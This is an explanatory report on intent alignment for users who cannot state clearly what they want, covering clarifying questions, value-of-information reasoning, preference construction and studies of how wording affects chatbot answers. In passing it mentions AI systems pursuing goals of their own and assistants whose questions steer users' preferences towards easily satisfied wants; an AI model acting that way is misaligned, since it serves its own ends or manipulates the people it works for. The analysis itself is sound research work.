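# Intent alignment for users who cannot clearly articulate what they want

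## What intent alignment means when a request is unclear

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. The term comes from AI safety research, where the main worry was that powerful future systems might pursue goals of their own. It applies equally to the assistants that people now ask about rashes, rent arrears and homework. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. The model has to work out what the user wants from the words they typed and whatever it has kept from earlier exchanges, but some users' words express what they want very poorly.

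In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as intent aligned "if it's trying to do what we want it to do". His usual example of failure is an AI that wants lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If an assistant buys someone apples because it believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Knowing her preferences better would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also try to do what she wants when deciding whether to ask about the fruit first, considering how much she cares, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

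Instruction following is narrower than intent alignment because it means carrying out a request as written. The two produce the same result when the request contains everything that matters, but they can differ when something is missing. For example, a tenant might ask for a formal letter telling her landlord that she is leaving next Friday. An assistant that follows the instruction writes the letter. If her contract requires a month's notice, the letter may cost her a month's rent. An assistant trying to do what she wanted would at least have mentioned the notice period.

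Christiano's definition allows an assistant to serve some people badly and still be aligned with them. A model that misreads every third message from people who spell poorly may still be trying as hard for them as for anyone else. If so, it is equally aligned with them but less competent. It is also hard to distinguish a mistake about what the user wants from a different goal, since nobody can directly observe what a model is trying to do. Researchers mostly measure whether the answer suited the person, so their results show how well models serve people's intentions and are only indirect evidence of motive.

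### How an assistant is trained

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they have the model repeatedly predict the next word in a huge body of text, and adjust the model after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including a badly spelled one, because the web text it was trained on contains plenty of bad spelling. But it does not yet behave like an assistant, and may well follow a question with five more, as if continuing an exam paper.

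Instruction tuning deals with that. Annotators, people whom a developer pays to write or rate responses, supply examples of requests with good responses, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Preference learning follows. The model produces two or more responses to the same request, an annotator picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices. Usually the developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score according to how likely people are to prefer it. The assistant then practises against that score, and habits that raise the score become more common. (Developers now add other kinds of practice, for example on programming tasks where a computer can check the result, and they often let models do part of the annotators' work.)

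The procedure's weak point for unclear requests is that the annotator usually did not write the request and sees the same words as the model. If the writer left out a fact that changes the right answer, the annotator does not know it either, and may prefer a fluent, complete-looking answer to a response that asks a clarifying question. Nothing in the procedure prevents this, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

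### Four difficulties in one message

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses a script to test whether models ask questions before giving advice. The patient's first message, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", leaves out important details. Over the next three messages, the patient reports vomiting since last night, feeling thirsty and tired, and having a "sugar problem" but skipping a "shot" because of not eating. By the end, the patient's belly hurts, their breathing is "kinda weird", and they plan to go to sleep.

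A clinician would suspect diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup of acids in the blood caused by a shortage of insulin. Vomiting is one of its symptoms. The patient presumably did not mention skipping insulin at the start because it sounds sensible to skip it when not eating.

The most visible problem in the opening message is a *difference in wording*, meaning the same information expressed with other spelling, grammar, vocabulary, order or dialect. The user misspells "poisoning" as "poisning", and later writes "sugar problem" for diabetes and "shot" for insulin. But the message is dangerous because of what it leaves out. "I have been vomiting, I feel unwell, and I suspect food poisoning" would be acceptable wording in any clinic, yet it leaves out the same information.

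*Missing information is* facts or preferences that the user has but does not state, often because the user does not know that they matter. In this example, the missing facts are the diabetes and the skipped dose. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misframed concern and a problem a clinician could work with. They point out that diabetes is an easy case, since most people who have it know that it is serious. A patient is less likely to mention a recent operation, a long journey or a new medicine unprompted.

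It is also unclear what the patient is asking for, because the message contains no question. The patient might want to know whether this is food poisoning, how to stop vomiting, or whether it is safe to wait until morning, and quite possibly has not decided which. A goal that the user has not settled is an *unformed want*, and no wording could yet express it in full. This example is mild because nearly everyone in this position wants to get better, and a doctor can work from that. Someone who asks for help with "a speech for my dad's 70th" or "what to do about my job" may have settled much less. Asking such a person for the missing details does not help, because those details do not exist yet.

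The fourth difficulty is that the user may be *unable to judge the answer*. When Hua and colleagues typed the opening message into ChatGPT in July 2026, the reply began with food poisoning and its symptoms, then suggested small sips of fluid and bland food. Further down, it advised urgent care for people with significant underlying conditions, and it ended with four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who read everything had a fair chance of getting the right advice. Hua and colleagues worry about the patient who feels too ill to read that far, decides that it is probably a stomach bug, and closes the chat. To this patient, advice that suits a stomach bug and advice that suits ketoacidosis look equally good. A patient who could see that the home-care advice was wrong would have to know that insulin mattered, and would probably have mentioned it in the opening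 message. So users who leave out important information also tend to judge the answer poorly, and the usual safeguard, a user who notices the mistake and complains, fails when the request is least complete.

The distinction matters because the problems need different remedies. A model that can handle any spelling has solved the wording problem but may still never ask about insulin. Questions bring out facts the user already has. When users haven't yet worked out what they want, a rough draft or a few options to react to will probably help more than a question. None of these remedies makes the user a better judge of the final answer, although a good question can at least show them that insulin is relevant.

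### The older account from library science

Librarians worked on this problem long before there were chatbots. Robert Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists about how they find out what a person wants to know when the person cannot describe it. He distinguished four levels of need:

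- The *visceral* need is the actual need before anyone has expressed it. It may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction, and it probably cannot be put into words.
- The *conscious* need is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would come out as an ambiguous ramble.
- The *formalized* need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The *compromised* need is the question as the person finally puts it to the system, recast to fit what the person thinks the files can deliver.

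By the time a request reaches the reference desk, it has usually become a compromised need, and it can look more precise than it is. Librarians told Taylor about a request for an address in a directory that grew into a search on molds, and about a person who wanted to check whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. "Maybe food poisoning" is a similar request. The patient has guessed which category of help might apply and given that guess instead of the symptoms.

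Taylor saw the librarian's job as working back with the person from the compromised need to the formalized one, and if possible to the conscious one, before searching. He identified five things that librarians try to establish: the subject, the person's objective, the person's background, how the question relates to the way the files are organised, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He thought the objective was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often say why they need it, and the reason may change the whole inquiry. Instruction following treats every request as what Taylor called a command, in which the person asks for a specific item they have already assumed will do, and the transaction ends when it arrives. He contrasted commands with questions, which describe an area of doubt and stay open to negotiation.

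Taylor's evidence is thin by present standards. He said that quantitative data on the process did not exist, and he took the four levels partly from earlier work instead of deriving them from his interviews. The interviewees all worked in special libraries, where the clients were highly motivated, critical people such as engineers and researchers. According to a 2015 reappraisal, also titled *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, he chose these libraries for their complex needs and structured professional language. The clients therefore had about the best vocabulary one could hope for and still did not ask for what they needed, which makes it likely that the problem is general. But his evidence gives little guidance on how to interview someone who reads with difficulty.

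Asking for information is hard even for articulate people, and the information scientist Nicholas Belkin's idea of an "anomalous state of knowledge", put forward in 1980, offers one reason. *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) explains that people look for information after noticing that their knowledge is inadequate for a problem they face. They generally cannot specify what would fix this, because they would have to describe something they do not know. Retrieval systems of the time followed what the paper calls the best-match principle, returning the document most like the request. This assumes that users can state every relevant aspect of their need. It also assumes that a request is the same kind of text as a document, even though authors write documents from what they know and users write requests because they lack knowledge.

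Belkin and colleagues proposed asking users to describe their problem and letting the system infer what they need. They interviewed people about their problems in a fairly free form and mapped how the concepts in each account were connected. Of 35 people, only two had states of knowledge for which best-match retrieval seemed appropriate. The researchers judged this from an intuitive reading of the maps in a design study, and they had not yet built a system that did better than best-match retrieval.

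Both accounts deal mainly with missing information and unformed wants. Neither Taylor nor Belkin and colleagues dwell on spelling, dialect or reading ability, which is unsurprising given the people they studied. A language model removes one constraint that Taylor described, because it can take in a rambling account of a problem and a catalogue could not, but the user still has to know that rambling is allowed.

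### What a doctor's history-taking adds

Doctors do something similar to the librarian's interview when they take a medical history. They ask about the complaint, and then about things the patient may see no reason to mention, such as existing illnesses and regular medicines. Because the doctor knows which facts matter and routinely asks about them, a patient who is vomiting can report taking insulin without knowing that the two are related.

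In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975), physicians at an outpatient clinic wrote down a diagnosis after taking the history and again after examining the patient. The researchers compared these with the diagnosis on record two months later. In 66 of 80 new patients, the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the diagnosis the clinic finally accepted. The physical examination helped in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

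The referral letter contributed to that result, though. In 37 patients the final diagnosis was the one the family doctor had already made, and in 34 the history led the physician to a different view. Chatbot users have no referral letter. The clinic's patients also had mostly non-urgent complaints, and Hampton and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings, so it is weak evidence about a patient with possible ketoacidosis. Other estimates are lower. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) cites a study of 630 patients in which the history decided 56% of diagnoses, and an American outpatient study that put the figure at 76%. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reports that the diagnosis was correct after the history in only 41% of 243 patients with chest symptoms. Even so,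 a few minutes of questions contributed a great deal in every one of these studies.

Doctors do not always find out why a patient has come. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* reports that clinicians drew out the patient's reason for the visit in 40 of 112 recorded consultations, and that in 27 of those 40 they interrupted the patient, after a median of 11 seconds. A comparison between an assistant and a doctor should be based on how doctors actually interview patients rather than on the textbook interview, which is a more demanding standard.

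### Which users, and which difficulties

This report is about people who regularly write unclear requests because of low literacy, little knowledge of the subject, a poor fit between their language and the model's, or a communication disability. Researchers and developers sometimes group them together as vulnerable or non-expert users, but their difficulties probably differ a good deal.

A person with low literacy is likely to have trouble with wording, and to leave things out because every extra sentence takes effort. A long written answer is also hard for them to check. They may still know exactly what they want to find out, such as whether a letter from the benefits office needs a reply by Friday.

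Users who know little about the subject have almost the opposite problem. A barrister with a broken boiler writes faultless sentences, so a spelling test would not reveal how little she knows about boilers. She omits the pressure reading because she doesn't know it matters, may not know whether she wants a repair or a replacement, and cannot tell good advice from bad.

When the user and the model are poorly matched in language, much of the difficulty lies with the model. A nurse who writes in a regional dialect, or in a language with little text on the web, may know exactly which facts matter and be able to judge the substance of a reply. She gets less useful help because the model handles her wording less well than the same content in standard English, or because it replies in a language she reads less easily.

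Communication disabilities vary too much for a single description. Someone with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may know what they want and have all the relevant knowledge, but be unable to find the words. Someone who types with a speech device may find the words easily but produce only a few a minute. Both will send short messages with information missing, but unlike the barrister, they may know quite well what they have left out. An open question that helps her could take them several more minutes to answer, while choosing from a short list of answers might take a few seconds. People with an intellectual disability may need help following the answer and deciding whether to trust it.

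## Theory: when an assistant should ask and when it should guess

Asking a question costs the user time and effort, and guessing wrong costs them too. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, compares the two through the *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant asks before it acts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, credit the idea to work by Ronald Howard and by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in the 1960s. With the cost of asking included, the formula is:

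$$\text{net value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c$$

Here *U(a)*, the utility of action *a*, measures how good the result is for the user. The first term is the expected utility of the best action after the user answers. The assistant doesn't know the answer yet, so it works out the best action for each possible answer and averages their expected utilities, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the expected utility of the best guess the assistant can make now. The last term, *c*, is the utility lost by asking. If the total is positive, the assistant should ask.

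A question therefore has value only if some answer to it would change what the assistant does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula without the cost term and trains a model to recover details missing from a request. In its example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Many systems instead pick the question that most reduces their uncertainty, and keep asking until they are confident enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a system may favour questions irrelevant to the task.

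### A farmer with yellow maize

Suppose a farmer writes that his maize leaves are yellow. The cause is either a nitrogen shortage, with probability 0.6, or streak virus, with probability 0.4. Right advice is worth 1 to him and wrong advice 0. If the assistant guesses nitrogen, the expected utility is 0.6.

It could instead ask a question whose answer would settle the matter. The farmer can answer with probability *q*, and otherwise says "I don't know", which leaves the assistant with its original guess. The expected utility after asking is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.6, or 0.6 + 0.4*q*, so the question adds 0.4*q*. Suppose that asking also reduces utility by 0.1. The question is then worth asking only if *q* is above 0.25. It is worth asking a farmer with *q* = 0.9, for whom it adds 0.36, but not a farmer with *q* = 0.2, for whom it adds only 0.08.

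"Is the chlorosis confined to the lower canopy?" is a good question for an agronomist but may be worthless to a farmer who doesn't know the word "chlorosis". Yet the farmer most needs the assistant to ask, because he didn't know which details to put in his message. Nitrogen shortage usually yellows the oldest leaves first, while streak virus leaves pale broken stripes on new ones, so the assistant could instead ask, "Are the yellow leaves the old ones near the ground, or do the new leaves have pale stripes?" This asks for much the same information, and most farmers could answer it by looking. Even if the plainer question were cruder and its answers pointed to the right cause only nine times in ten, it would add 0.27 at *q* = 0.9 and still be well worth asking.

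A question can have a positive average net value even when it leaves some users worse off. If half of the farmers have *q* = 0.9 and half have *q* = 0.2, the technical question has an average net value of 0.12 per farmer. A developer who looked only at that average would keep the question, although half of the farmers would be slightly better off without it.

The example also assumes that people who don't know the answer will say so. A farmer who feels he ought to answer might pick an answer at random. If the assistant believes him, its advice is right with probability 0.5, compared with 0.6 if it had guessed, and he has also had the trouble of answering a question. An explicit "not sure" option is an easy way to guard against this.

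The stakes matter as much as *q*. If the harvest were worth ten times as much and nothing else changed, the technical question would add 0.8 even at *q* = 0.2. So the assistant helping the vomiting patient should ask about diabetes even if a clear answer seems unlikely.

### Asking, acting and doing nothing

The formula reached software design well before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. Two of them are to consider uncertainty about the user's goals and to use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

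An assistant can act, do nothing or ask, and the utility of each option can depend on whether the user wants help. As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 otherwise, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants help and 1 otherwise, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The best policy is to do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.25, act when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user finds questions tiring, so that asking is worth only 0.6, the assistant should ask only when the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. Under this theory, an assistant should therefore guess more often with users who struggle to answer questions, unless the designer can make the questions easier.

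Horvitz also allowed an assistant to do less than the full task, provided it did that part correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of inventing an appointment. For the farmer, the equivalent would be advice that holds whichever cause is right, such as not buying fertiliser until he has looked for stripes.

LookOut decided about one question at a time, whereas *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats elicitation as a series of decisions, in which each answer affects which question is worth asking next. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants. Boutilier's model allows for mistakes in users' answers and penalizes questions according to how difficult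 the user is likely to find them.

One of Boutilier's examples shows why looking only one question ahead can fail. A user likes two of six possible outcomes, and the system knows only that the two are neighbours in a ring. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or a gamble between two neighbouring outcomes. If it asks whether the user likes the first outcome and the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth about 0.73, still less than the safe option. No single answer changes the decision, so a system that looks one step ahead asks nothing and takes the safe option. But after that "yes", one more question would identify the pair, and the right gamble would be worth about 0.95. Much of a medical history probably works like this. For example, learning that a patient has diabetes is most useful because it prompts the question about insulin.

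Researchers have since applied this approach to language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model weigh the expected gain from asking against the mental effort that answering demands of the user, in tasks from flight booking to medical diagnosis. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds the option of searching for the missing information elsewhere, which saves the user's attention for questions only they can answer. That could help the farmer with *q* = 0.2 if, for example, the assistant could look up reports of streak virus in his district.

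### Guessing first and being corrected

An assistant can also act on its best guess and wait for the user to object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option in their method, REVOIR, in which a language model generates guesses about what the user might want, simulates the user's replies, and compares the value of asking with that of acting. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, because a correction often took the place of a question. In a second test, on household tasks without corrections, REVOIR's best version satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

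Users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a farmer with the wrong diagnosis may notice nothing until weeks later, when the fertiliser has failed to work. For him, acting first loses most of its advantage over asking first.

Asking can also make people check less. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Two of every three answers broke a requirement displayed on the screen. People who had answered questions read the response for 55 seconds on average, against 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, against 39%. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than one elsewhere (43%), presumably because they felt that part was settled. They also accepted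 more of the correct answers, so the effect was not all bad. The participants were native English speakers and mostly regular users of AI, and people who find checking harder may react differently. The usual formula for deciding when to ask counts what the assistant learns from a question but omits the effect on how carefully the user checks the answer.

### Inferring wants from imperfect behaviour

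To use any of these methods, an assistant needs a model of how wants lead to words. The most common one in alignment research is the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. It assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the mistake would be worse. The probability of a choice *c* is

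$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If one of two options is better by 1 unit of utility, a person with β = 0 picks it half the time, a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a person with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. Researchers have applied the same model to what people say, treating a message as a choice among possible messages.

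This works fairly well for typing errors, which vary from one message to the next and tend to cancel out, but badly when someone has the same difficulty every time. Suppose the assistant has learned that nine in ten users with streak virus mention stripes, and that users with a nitrogen shortage never do. Because the farmer hasn't mentioned any, Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, raises the probability of a nitrogen shortage from 0.6 to 0.94. Even a question he would certainly answer would now raise the chance of a correct recommendation by only 0.06, so the assistant recommends fertiliser without asking. But if this farmer would never have mentioned stripes, because he doesn't know that they matter, his silence is not evidence of either cause. The probability is still 0.6, and the plain question is still worth asking. If he writes again and still doesn't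 mention stripes, an assistant that treats each omission as an independent slip becomes even more confident that the cause is nitrogen.

Setting β lower for such users creates a different problem, because the assistant then learns little from what they write and falls back on what the typical user wants.

An assistant may also mistake a difficulty for a preference. Someone who writes four-word messages because spelling is hard may get short, shallow answers, as if they preferred brevity. Someone who always picks the first of four options because reading all four is exhausting may appear to prefer whatever comes first.

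Behaviour alone cannot fully separate these explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors, including the absurd one in which people try to get what they want least. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule that out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On that assumption, when someone finds writing hard, a short message mainly reflects that difficulty, but the assistant still has to know that they find it hard. The approach also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, but a long pause from someone who uses a speech device may only mean that they are typing.

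### Whether there is a fixed want to find

Boutilier's model assumes that the user's utility function "never changes" while the system asks about it. The farmer more or less fits that assumption, since he wants a healthy crop before and after the conversation, but psychologists have found many cases that do not.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts an experiment in which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, each bet wins 9 chips. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. So the bet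 they seemed to prefer depended on how the experimenters asked.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with an experiment designed around thirteen objections, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, especially when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. He borrows a comparison from work on valuing the environment, which describes the people who design such questions as more like architects than archaeologists uncovering what is there.

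According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences, often by using methods that make such effects as likely as possible. He thinks lasting inherent preferences are common and important. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that stable preferences are compatible with construction, and that Simonson's idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear. Both sides accept that some preferences are stable, and the market experiments suggest that practice and feedback can make people more consistent. Someone who orders the same groceries every week probably has a stable preference the assistant can find, but a person choosing a cancer treatment for the first time may firmly want to live and still have no settled view on how much nausea they would accept for a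 few extra months.

### Questions that steer the answer

If people form a want while answering a question, the question helps to shape it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. They cite the well-known finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They also report that making a choice is most likely to change a person's preferences when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks whether a speech for someone's father should be "funny or touching" excludes an honest speech about a difficult man, and a user who struggles to put things into words is less likely to object that neither option fits.

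The value-of-information formula can't detect this. It measures success by what users want after answering, so a question that pushed them towards wants that are easy to satisfy would score well. Kanwal and Tran discuss a strict safeguard, proposed by Micah Carroll and others, under which influence is acceptable only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, but few other actions do. Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, and ask whether people endorse the result later. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and they leave open how to measure most of its quantities.

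An assistant can't really avoid influencing people, since even a blank text box affects what they ask for. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that doctors who explain treatment options are helping to construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously without dominating them. An assistant could at least describe the drawbacks of each option, let the user choose "neither", and ask about an important choice in two different ways. If the answers differ, the user probably hasn't formed a preference yet. The second question adds to the user's burden, so it makes sense only when a good deal is at stake.

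Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is also an author of the REVOIR paper.) People's preferences change, depend on context, and can be incomplete. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. A single utility number cannot represent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept such numbers for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one thing off against another, such as buying groceries, so their criticism does not apply to the maize calculation. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake would negotiate.

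This works better for users who don't yet know what they want, because a good assistant can help them think without pretending they had an answer all along. But it moves part of the decision from the user to whoever sets the standards. People who struggle to tell a chatbot what they want will probably struggle at least as much to be heard when those standards are negotiated.

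## Controlled tests: the same request in different words or from a different user

In a controlled test, a researcher gives the same model several versions of one task, such as an exam question, changing only the wording or the description of the person asking. If one version gets worse answers, the wording or the description is the likely cause. The task is kept the same because people ask a chatbot for different things, so comparing the answers they usually get would not show whether it treats them differently.

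These tests work only if all the versions ask for the same thing, which is hard to ensure. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the request, and it can drop or add a fact. Models also give varying answers to an identical message, so a careful study first measures how often this happens.

### Exam questions in plain words

In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleanest tests of how wording affects a model's answers. They had GPT-5.5 write three versions of multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, as a person with low literacy, an everyday user and an educated layperson might put them. They told it to keep every symptom, treatment and answer option. A fourth version, meant to represent an expert user of chatbots, put advice to reason systematically before the original question. GPT-5.4-mini then answered every version.

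It got 82.4% right in the low-literacy wording, 82.6% in the original, 82.7% in the everyday wording, 82.9% in the educated wording and 83.4% with the expert's advice. Only the gap between the lowest and highest figures was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9 points. That was one of ten comparisons, so it could easily be chance. The expert version also differs from the low-literacy one in both its wording and the added advice. Only the wording differs between the low-literacy version and the original question, and there the low-literacy version scored 0.2 points lower, with an interval from 1.5 points higher to 1.9 points lower.

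For this model and this test, plain wording barely hurt the model's performance, probably because the rewritten questions still contained all the information it needed. An exam question has to include enough facts to make exactly one option right. Recognising "sugar problem" as diabetes is easy for a model whose training text is full of such phrases. The model can also infer from the answer options what kind of answer the person wants. The test therefore includes only one of the four difficulties in the vomiting patient's message, the wording.

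### Letting a model rewrite the request

Jin and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before the main model sees a request, a language model rewrites it in a clearer and more standard form and adds some guidance on how to reason. In principle, the rewriter is looking for

$$\max_{x'} P(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x, x') \ge \tau$$

where *x* is the user's message, *x′* is the new version, *P* is how well the main model can be expected to do with it, and *S* is how similar the two are in meaning. The threshold τ is meant to stop the rewriter from improving the result by changing the question. In one example, the rewriter turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". In another, it sorted a long, unstructured case under headings such as history and current medications.

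Accuracy on the low-literacy versions rose from 82.4% to 83.4%, and on the expert versions from 83.4% to 83.9%, which halved the gap between them. The everyday versions gained 1.1 points, slightly more than the low-literacy ones. Since every group improved, part of the gain may come from the added reasoning guidance rather than from clearer wording.

Jin and colleagues warn that a rewriter may alter ambiguous requests, leave out relevant details or introduce interpretations that the user's words don't support. Their HIV example shows how easily this could happen outside an exam. A patient who types "3 HIV medicines" may be counting tablets, and a single HIV tablet often combines several drugs, so a rewriter that took the phrase to mean three drugs would be guessing. It would also be guessing if it turned "sugar problem" into "type 2 diabetes", the more common type. The main model would then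 receive a specific clinical term, which would give it less reason to ask a question than the patient's own words would. A similarity threshold might not catch either mistake, because the original and rewritten requests mean nearly the same thing apart from the one detail that matters.

Giving the main model both the original and the rewritten request would be safer, as would showing the user the rewritten one in plain language and asking whether it is right. Asking the user is a clarifying question, though, and takes their time and effort like any other. A rewriter also can't restore information the user never mentioned, such as a patient's insulin dose.

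### Fluency in everyday writing tasks

Most requests to chatbots have no single right answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied requests for help with writing, such as drafting an email or summarising a text. They took messages that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The levels run from 1 to 4 on five dimensions from a rubric for grading learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English versions.

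The researchers gave the same sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model rated each answer on a five-point scale. Each one-point rise in a fluency dimension was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The regression leaves out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. If the remaining four effects simply add up, a message at the bottom of every scale would get an answer roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than one at the top. That is a larger drop than the regression would predict for a model a thousand times smaller, though few real messages are likely to be that bad in every respect.

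This effect is much larger than the one on exam questions. Open-ended tasks leave more room for a mediocre answer, and some of the 34 models are very small. The content dimension also covers more than wording. For the lowest level of content, the translator had instructions to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", which removes information. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, so some of the apparent penalty for poor English is probably a penalty for missing information. The mechanics result is better evidence that spelling and punctuation matter in themselves.

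The scoring may add to this confusion, because the judge saw a good translation of the original request instead of the clumsy version that the model had answered. If the clumsy version had lost a detail, the judge could mark the model down for the translator's omission. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some meaning was lost. In a second analysis, the researchers used three models to compare pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, while organisation made almost no difference. Better grammar was associated with worse answers, which is hard to explain.

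Zhou and colleagues also checked whether models copy the user's style. The 34 models hardly ever reproduced spelling or grammar errors. But when a request was weakly organised or had a limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness. This second finding is based on only three fairly small models. Simple vocabulary may be welcome when the user wants something explained, but it could do harm in a job application, where the user may have turned to the assistant to avoid sounding like that. Weak organisation is also harder for the user to notice than a spelling mistake.

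The judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average of two human raters' scores on 100 answers. The poor English is also synthetic, and all of it comes from Chinese. One of the lowest-level examples begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", then lists what the reply must contain and how long it should be. This request is well specified despite its broken English, whereas someone who writes little because writing is hard would probably send something much shorter.

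### Health questions that get thinner answers

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used free-text health questions, which are closer to what the vomiting patient sent. The team wrote 60 low-risk questions on subjects such as vaccines and osteoporosis and expanded them into 4,320 prompts. The prompts varied in language (English or Chinese), register (formal or colloquial) and signs of health literacy, such as medical vocabulary and clear structure. The models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

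The models almost never evaded a question or obscured the answer with disclaimers, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models gave less thorough answers to low-literacy wording. On five-point scales, these answers scored 0.12 points worse on omitting important content, 0.10 worse on completeness and 0.08 worse on practical next steps. These differences are small compared with the 0.65 points by which Llama trailed GPT-5.4 on omissions. Colloquial phrasing made no difference to how much the answers left out, so the cause seems to be the missing medical vocabulary and structure rather than a chatty tone.

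A less detailed answer is not always worse. One of the 60 questions concerns the "osteoclast activation mechanism" in osteoporosis, and a person who instead asks why older women's bones get weak may want less biochemistry. Xu and colleagues did not penalise plain language, but the judging model scored completeness against a fixed checklist for each question, so it could count a sensible simplification as an omission. The loss of practical next steps is harder to justify, since people with little medical knowledge need them at least as much as anyone.

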